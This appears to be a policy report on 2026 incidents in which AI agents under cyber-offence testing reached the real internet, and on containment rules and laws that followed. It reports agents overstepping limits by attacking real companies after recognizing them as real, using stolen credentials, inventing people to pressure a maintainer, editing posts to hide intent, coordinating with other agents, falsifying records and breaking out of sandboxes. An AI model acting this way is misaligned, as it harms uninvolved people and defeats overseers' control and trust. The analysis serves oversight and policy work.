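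In the first incident, the name of an invented target company matched a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay," but it then concluded that it was inside a simulation.

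In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The newest of the three models was the only one that stopped. Anthropic considers this consistent with models improving, but warns that three isolated cases are not enough to establish that. But in September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

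The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest ones, which happened well before the attack on Hugging Face.

Other developers had used the same flawed test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links Irregular's error to incidents at Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single scenario, in which an invented company shared a name with a real website. But Anthropic's three incidents, all caused by the open connection, arose in three different scenarios, so choosing a better name would have prevented only one of them.

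Irregular gives some good reasons for missing the problem. In a hacking test, nearly everything in the logs looks like an attack, and the incidents usually came after hundreds of steps. Irregular also typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an assessment, while a European bank has up to six months just to settle the scope of its compulsory test.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both kinds of failure. It said the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The later account fits the evidence better, because the misconfiguration explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it kept attacking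 after recognizing that the company was real.

### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI intentionally gave its agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' classifiers, which are filters that block misuse. It tested seven models on the same kind of hacking challenge, in 122 runs altogether. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations between July 25 and 28.

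In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

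AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on the morning of July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. AISI was much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran.

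In some runs, mistaken instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable by permitted means. But agents also went out of scope in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake does not fully explain the behavior. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of AISI's technical report that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online.

AISI says it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It had some warning, having reported in April that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. On July 21, a week before it discovered the incident, it also reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

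Pinsent Masons also mentions commentators who suspected a stunt to make the developers' models look powerful. But Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI said anything about it, so at least that incident was not made up by the developer.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs and ten runs in 122

Anthropic's three incidents come to about 2 per 100,000 runs. The first incident involved four runs, so six runs were affected in total, or about 4 per 100,000. AISI's rate of 8.2 percent is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of affected runs.

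| Test runs | Total | Runs with an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, all seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, the other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The two rates are based on different kinds of runs, so this gap does not mean that AISI ran its tests 1,900 times less safely. All of AISI's agents had internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained it. Anthropic's disclosure does not include the number of those runs that had an open connection. If only 1,000 did, the rate among them would be 0.6 percent.

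The two organizations also counted different events. Anthropic counted cases in which a model got into someone else's system without permission, while AISI counted actions aimed at real people and organizations, including failed attempts. Anthropic's narrower definition would exclude most, perhaps all, of AISI's cases.

AISI's runs were not independent either, because some agents reused what others had left behind. The ten affected runs may therefore reflect only a few separate failures, which makes the difference between Mythos 5 and the other models less certain than it looks. Even if the runs had been independent, 44 clean runs would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 7 percent, by the rule of three.

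Irregular puts its own rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. This sounds very low, but assessing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.39

A developer could therefore have a 39 percent chance of attacking a stranger in a single round of testing.

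All these rates leave out undetected events. On July 22, Anthropic knew of no break-ins in its 141,006 runs. The rule of three is a sound formula, but applying it to that mistaken count of zero would have put the highest plausible rate at about 2 affected runs per 100,000. The review then found about 4 per 100,000.

The new count may be too low as well. If the review caught half of the affected runs, the true number is 12. Anthropic could estimate the share it catches by planting known break-ins among its transcripts and counting how many its reviewers find. AISI had only 122 runs to examine and used expert readers as well as software, so it probably missed less. By October, after later disclosures, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* counted four versions of Claude that had breached outside systems, one more than Anthropic had reported in July.

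Gene therapy researchers also failed to report most adverse events properly until a patient's death led NIH to ask about them. In medicine, a report is usually missing because a person failed to send it, but in AI testing the agent may also falsify the record, as some agents did at OpenAI.

### New containment rules

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on July 23 and had resumed them by August 31. It conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. A new monitor blocks a model's action if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, then ends the run and alerts a person. A search of recent internal tests found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

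Anthropic also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Tests run in a sandbox without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, the model tries to escape the sandbox under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
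- The tester confirms that the task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way.
- The instructions list the permitted targets and actions. They tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access, which may be untrue.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stops any run that goes out of scope.

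If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes wrong. These practices address all three causes of the summer's incidents. Bank testers already had written target lists and kill switches. Anthropic's practices are the closest thing to a peer-developed code for containing AI tests, but a single developer wrote them. An outside tester that refuses them presumably risks losing access to Anthropic's models, much as a university could lose its NIH grants. Anthropic says it follows the practices itself, but no outside tester has similar power over it.

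Irregular disabled the faulty scenario and plans to recheck each test before every run, since someone may register a real website under a name that was fictional when the test was written. It is also expanding human review of what models do during tests.

AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and better-designed tests, including checks that the tasks are solvable. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that the institute had made all three changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most testing. The pause had lasted about two months.

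SC Media's commentary proposes that testers keep a dated record of every run, including its network settings and permitted targets, and notify every customer whose runs used a faulty setup. This would have helped Irregular's customers, several of whom had used the same flawed scenario. The records would also show how many runs actually gave a model internet access, the missing figure needed to calculate a meaningful incident rate.

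None of these documents is a shared containment standard. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12, AISI was still offering to help developers establish best practice that might later inform formal standards, and said it did not want to impose requirements on them. Irregular has promised a white paper on running hacking tests securely. RUSI (2026), a report by a British defense think tank with support from Google, proposes a shared framework for the related problem of giving outside evaluators access to models while protecting the models from theft.

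Better containment may not be enough as models improve. Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to concentrate on securing test environments, because agents will be much more capable in six months and may still want to cheat. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, never solved AISI's hardest practice network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted weakness, but it was a simulation, and the result does not show that the models could get past a capable security team. Still, a sandbox that could hold GPT-5.6 Sol may not hold later models.

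An experiment by Anthropic supports Cotra's concern about motives. The company trained a model in 80 environments where earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organizations' systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree, but that is only partly reassuring, since two of its released models had attacked real companies that year. If training teaches agents to value a high score above everything else, developers need to fix the training as well as the sandbox.

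Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that in September OpenAI disclosed another escape after its first repairs and paused training for the second time in three months.

### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer and can question staff and observe training. Anthropic says the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's.

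Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide reports that this caused a dispute because Anthropic will pay for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture would probably not meet that condition. Its size may make it less dependent on any one client than a small evaluator, but it still has a reason to want Anthropic's products to succeed. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

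In November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, partly to meet its commitments under a White House accord. ITPro describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
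- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Its role is therefore closer to a consultant's than an inspector's. The other three are more like inspectors, but OpenAI chose them and can decide whether to renew the arrangement.

The field also relies heavily on METR. It investigated OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic and AISI both planned to have it review theirs. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI or for a recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that assessment, with METR approving the final text. In August, METR (2026) said an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. In the same post, it disclosed that attackers had stolen one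 of its access keys in March, which illustrates the risk that RUSI wants to control.

Access can produce useful warnings. For its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without any human's knowledge. OpenAI's agents broke out soon afterward. METR had identified a closely related danger but, like INPO at Peach Bottom, had no power to stop the work.

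### Does the response justify trust?

The organizations disclosed a good deal that they could have kept quiet. Anthropic searched its records without waiting for a complaint and told victims about intrusions they had not noticed. Covino and colleagues think that state laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report even the attack on Hugging Face. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told The Indian Express that AISI had caught its agents and "stopped it quickly." The testers also lost time to the pauses, which is some evidence that they took the failures seriously.

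But openness after an accident is weaker evidence than a good record kept beforehand. Scientific divers could show OSHA years of records on dives and injuries when they asked for an exemption. AI testers began large-scale searches for break-ins only after Hugging Face had caught one. OpenAI had seen warning signs in May, and California alleges in a lawsuit that the company had 80 incidents involving loss of control. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, told reporters that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models."

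Chan's side has the better case on the narrower question of whether the testers' own rules could replace a statute. The people who could be hurt had not agreed to take part, and the testers still have no reliable count of incidents. A few years of complete records under the new rules could change this assessment, especially if they included near misses. The British government said in October that it would look at how to report near misses, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, told ITPro that the government's plans put no obligation on AI developers.

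AISI's incident also shows that public ownership does not prevent these failures. Its staff do not sell models, but like much of the industry, they had left internet access open after models had become more dangerous. However, AISI tests models rather than regulating them, and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out that it cannot approve or ban a model. AISI's failure is good evidence that government testers need containment rules too, but weak evidence about how well a public inspector with the power to stop a dangerous test would perform.

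## How current and proposed AI laws use industry-written testing practice

Lawmakers began writing AI companies' testing practices into law before the test failures of 2026, and the failures sped them up. The resulting laws and bills all draw on the companies' practices, but they differ in who decides whether a company has tested enough and what happens if it hasn't.

### Europe: a code as evidence of compliance

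The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk." It presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, the Act's term for red teaming. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act does not list the tests or define a passing result.

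A code of practice fills much of that gap. Under Article 56, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, must encourage and help with such codes. Independent experts drafted this one, with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. The Commission published it in July 2025. It is a hybrid, like the NIH Guidelines, because developers influenced the text but did not control it.

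The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits signatories to write a safety framework, test models before release and bring in independent outside evaluators. A signatory may skip the outside evaluation if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The signatories in 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the EU AI Act.

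Article 55 lets a provider rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, and only that standard would create a presumption of conformity. Signing the code therefore gives a company an accepted way to show compliance but does not prove it, and the Commission can find a signatory in breach without having to rebut a presumption. A company that has not signed must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance." British divers who depart from their approved code are in much the same position. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that has not signed compare its own measures with those in the code, so even Meta, which rejected the code, may end up using it as a benchmark.

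Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to fix the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers make the Commission a much stronger enforcer than any professional society. But the Act mainly concerns providers that put models on the European market. It is less clear how far it applies to a hacking test of an unreleased model, or to an outside tester such as Irregular.

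Developers want industry to have a larger role. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, to handle cybersecurity risks, and said these practices could prevent a "race to the bottom." The code already gives them some of this flexibility because it can change more easily than the Act. They would gain more influence if industry also drafted the text.

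### American states: keeping published promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the testing standard to each company. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. It must then follow that framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue.

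California's SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promise enforceable, but it does not require the promise to be strict. A developer that commits to little testing risks embarrassment more than a fine. Anthropic backed the bill before it passed, although it preferred national rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, lets each developer write its own framework. But it also creates a state oversight office and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

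Illinois goes further on checking by requiring an outside audit every year from 2028 under SB 315, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can find that a company broke its own rules even if nothing has gone wrong. But the certificates under Responsible Care showed that an audit may achieve little when the company chooses its own targets. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the organizations that verify and audit AI systems, not with how developers test.

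SB 53 also has a gap for hazardous tests, because a developer must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, which helps explain why Covino and colleagues thought state law probably did not require OpenAI to report it.

### Voluntary schemes in Washington

The federal government has so far relied mostly on voluntary measures. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design pre-release tests of advanced models' hacking ability. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline, but companies can decline to take part. The framework may give officials early warning about a dangerous model, but it is less useful when a company does not want to be tested.

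On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Forbes's *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord is firmer than the 2023 White House commitments in one respect, because it calls for an auditor as well as testing. It seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI reached agreements with four evaluators in November. But companies have a poor record on the earlier red-teaming commitment, which is a reason to wait for evidence before relying on the accord.

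### The FRONTIER Act: federal minimums and licensed verifiers

The most developed federal proposal began as a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists greater national uniformity among the draft's aims. The sponsors later split the 269-page draft into 11 bills and introduced its main safety provisions separately on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act.

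The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the basic idea of SB 53. Each large developer would write, publish and follow its own framework, and explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted" industry practice. The bill also creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for these frameworks and review them every year, so a company could no longer comply with a framework that lacks meaningful commitments.

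Larger companies have greater duties, but all the duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold.

| Developer | Size, measured over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also write and follow a framework; undergo a yearly audit |
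| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier |

The yearly auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while the licensed verifier (the bill's "independent verification organization") assesses whether the framework is good enough. That assessment addresses the main weakness of certification under Responsible Care.

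Private verifiers would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would license only those with adequate plans. Licensed verifiers would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not hold back bad news. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator and can draw on the same technical innovation as the developers.

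Developers would still choose and pay the people who check them. The bill forbids payment that depends on the yearly audit's results, and bars an audit if either side has a financial interest in the other. It does not define a financial interest, so a joint business group like the one Anthropic has with Accenture may or may not count. Verifiers face a stricter rule. A verifier loses its license if a model it approved proves inadequately safe, unless it had already found the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives it good reason to check carefully, and perhaps also to pad its reports with warnings.

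The standard that verifiers apply is looser than it may sound. Risk reduction is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each one is. A natural way to write this is

*B* > *p* × *H*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the chance of a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do. Suppose that a model should bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 5 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the model passes. Many people would not accept a one in twenty chance of such a disaster, particularly if the benefits went to somebody else. OSHA's variances for divers set a stricter test, since the employer's method had to protect workers as well as the standard did.

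Developers could still change their frameworks, but they would have 30 days after a material change to publish their reasons. If the bill had been law in February, Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause as long as the weaker policy still met the federal minimum, but a verifier would have had to judge whether the new policy was adequate.

### What the bill would have done about the 2026 tests

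The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer must report such an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The attack on Hugging Face would very probably have qualified.

A deadline would not have changed much in that case. OpenAI announced the escape two or three days after finding evidence of it, close to the 72-hour limit, without being required to. The longer delay came before anyone noticed the escape, and a reporting rule cannot make a company notice sooner. A report on the breakouts that OpenAI's staff saw in May might have helped more, but it is uncertain whether those would have counted as loss of control, because the bill does not define the term.

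The subjects a framework must cover include risk thresholds, outside assessment and protection of model weights, but not containment during tests. The Under Secretary could add containment to the minimum requirements. Otherwise, a company could describe in detail how it measures a model's hacking skill without promising to check that the test is offline.

The bill also leaves a gap around outside testers. Its duties fall on developers and licensed verifiers, and giving a model to another organization mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. An ordinary testing contractor would therefore answer to the developer that hired it, as Irregular does now. EU law, by contrast, sets qualifications for people who test banks through simulated attacks, and it lets an authority reject them.

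The bill would create a public authority that could stop dangerous work. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days on a full one. Ignoring such an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, ten times the ordinary penalty, and willful violations would be crimes.

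But the Secretary may act only against an imminent risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Nothing in the 2026 tests came close to that threshold. An official who learned that a test environment had an open internet connection probably could not use this power to close it unless the model seemed able to cause harm on that scale.

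### The November rewrite and Anthropic's draft

On November 19, Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act but not its full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the act would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, so Trahan may not need him in the next Congress. But the bill must be reintroduced if it does not pass by January, and Trump could veto it.

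Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico revealed on October 16. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic based the bill on a framework it published in June, which applies only to developers that build very large models and have annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion.

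Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act use the same thresholds for harm but give the government different powers. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, while the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would need a license that officials can refuse or revoke. Commerce would also have to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model under Anthropic's draft. The draft covers fewer causes of harm. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that evade their developers' control. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

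Requiring a hearing before a judge first protects companies from officials who act for political reasons, and Anthropic has cause to worry about this. In June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But a hearing takes time, and there may be little of it if a model is already out of control. The FRONTIER Act seems the better compromise, because the Secretary can act first and must then justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

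| Law or proposal | Who decides how to test | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Signatories follow the code; others must justify their own methods | The European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Each developer | The attorney general, who can sue |
| New York RAISE Act | Each developer | A state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Each developer | An outside auditor, from 2028 |
| White House accord | Each developer | An external auditor, without legal force |
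| FRONTIER Act, July text | Each developer, above a federal minimum | An auditor and, for the largest, a licensed verifier |
| Anthropic's draft | Each developer | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |

### Should government write the standard?

On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals told Senate leaders that government, "not AI companies," must set binding safety standards, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and FAR.AI, a research organization that tests models. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal law that would let states set stricter rules. They argued that under voluntary transparency, companies disclose only what they choose to.

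In July 2025, Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be especially counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months, as quoted in SD Times' *Anthropic proposes transparency framework for frontier AI development*. It still wanted the law to forbid companies from lying about whether they follow their frameworks. In its 2026 draft, Anthropic asks for considerably more regulation, including compulsory testing and outside evaluation.

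Anthropic's argument is right for tests that measure what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra solved a practice network that a model released only months earlier could not, so a statute that named that network as the test would already be obsolete. But the argument is much weaker for containment. The best sandbox design will change, but testers will still need to check the connection before a run, list the permitted targets, keep complete records and have a way to stop. A legislature could require these steps without choosing any software. OSHA did something similar when it specified who must control a scientific dive and left the depth limits to the divers.

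The coalition's letter does not make this distinction. It argues convincingly that companies should not decide alone what the public must tolerate, and the incidents of 2026 support that view. But it does not explain how officials would acquire the technical knowledge to write good tests. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this gap by letting verifiers propose methods and giving officials the final say. Public Knowledge, which signed the letter, also supports the bill.

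### The fight over state laws

Lawmakers have been more divided over whether Congress should preempt state AI laws, meaning override them with a national law, than over the content of the safety rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

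The White House has also lobbied state legislators. In February 2026 it wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that a frontier AI bill there was "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

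Companies want one set of AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count by CCIA, a technology trade association, of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Most state AI bills have nothing to do with dangerous tests. The state laws on frontier safety are mainly three broadly similar ones in California, New York and Illinois.

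The June draft in Congress would have frozen some state AI laws for three years. At a debate in December, Fiefia objected to a freeze of that length because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The narrower July bill covered only transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but its preemption had no end date.

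Timing was a more serious problem. ARI pointed out that preemption would start at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to build. The bill's deadlines support this concern. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first license to hire a verifier. Even if Commerce issued a license on the day it finished the rules, verification might not begin for about 18 months. The duty to publish a framework would not apply for a year. In the meantime, state duties would be gone and companies would follow rules of their own choosing, so industry codes would replace the statutes by default.

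In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. This condition is sensible and would add little burden for companies, which already have to comply with those laws.

Trahan's November outline would go further by keeping any state law more protective than the federal one, an arrangement called floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might require faster incident reports but weaker audits than federal law does. Floor preemption would also leave much of the variation between state laws that companies complain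 about, but it would remove the risk that Congress abolishes a strict state duty before a federal one exists.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Prosecutors can sometimes act against AI companies without an AI-specific law. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco over its testing. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* calls this the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

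The suit makes two claims, both under general law rather than SB 53. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The state also calls the testing a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists further allegations, including that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

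Bonta described the attack on Hugging Face as "only one of 80 known incidents." The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have harmed nobody outside the company. No one can calculate a rate without the number of tests. The count does suggest that the July escape was not a freak event, which matters because Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

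OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and he pointed to OpenAI's published investigations and stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His reply was a press statement rather than a legal defense, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

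Following common industry practice is usually evidence of reasonable care, but not proof of it. The best-known American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, from 1932. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. That was a negligence case under maritime law, so it does not bind a California court deciding a nuisance claim, but a judge may well find the reasoning persuasive.

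Industry practice would help OpenAI most against the nuisance claim. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could answer that the tests protect the public and that other careful organizations also failed to contain them. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI partly support this. But AISI stopped its runs within an hour of noticing something wrong, while OpenAI took more than a week to discover the escape from its own testing, so the comparison could also hurt OpenAI.

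Industry custom would help much less against the other claim, that OpenAI misdescribed its safeguards, because it would not matter that its rivals' safeguards were equally poor. A custom among testers also cannot replace the consent of the company whose computers they enter, just as a professional code cannot replace a bank's consent to being tested.

OpenAI would have a better argument if it could show that it had followed a detailed containment standard that others respected, but no such standard existed in July. That also makes the state's task harder, because Bonta cannot point to a written rule that OpenAI broke and must instead persuade the court that the company's precautions were inadequate.

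The financial penalties may be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities. The court could count violations differently. The state is also seeking any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter most. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge would then have to decide what counts as secure, probably using the practices Anthropic and AISI wrote after their own failures. The order would bind only OpenAI, but the preemption clause in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would not prevent similar suits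 against other developers, because it exempts laws that apply to businesses generally.

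## The proposal for a supervised industry regulator of frontier AI

A lawsuit like California's comes only after something has gone wrong. In 2026 a law student, several AI executives and reportedly the Treasury secretary backed a permanent body that would write and enforce safety rules for every frontier developer. AI companies would fund the body and help run it under a government agency's supervision, making it a self-regulatory organization. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms.

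### How FINRA works

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues for copying FINRA, a private nonprofit. Thomas was a student at Harvard Law School when the legal website Lawfare published the article in April. A firm that trades securities for the American public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion ends its business, a far heavier penalty than a chemical company faced for leaving its trade association. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees, according to Thomas.

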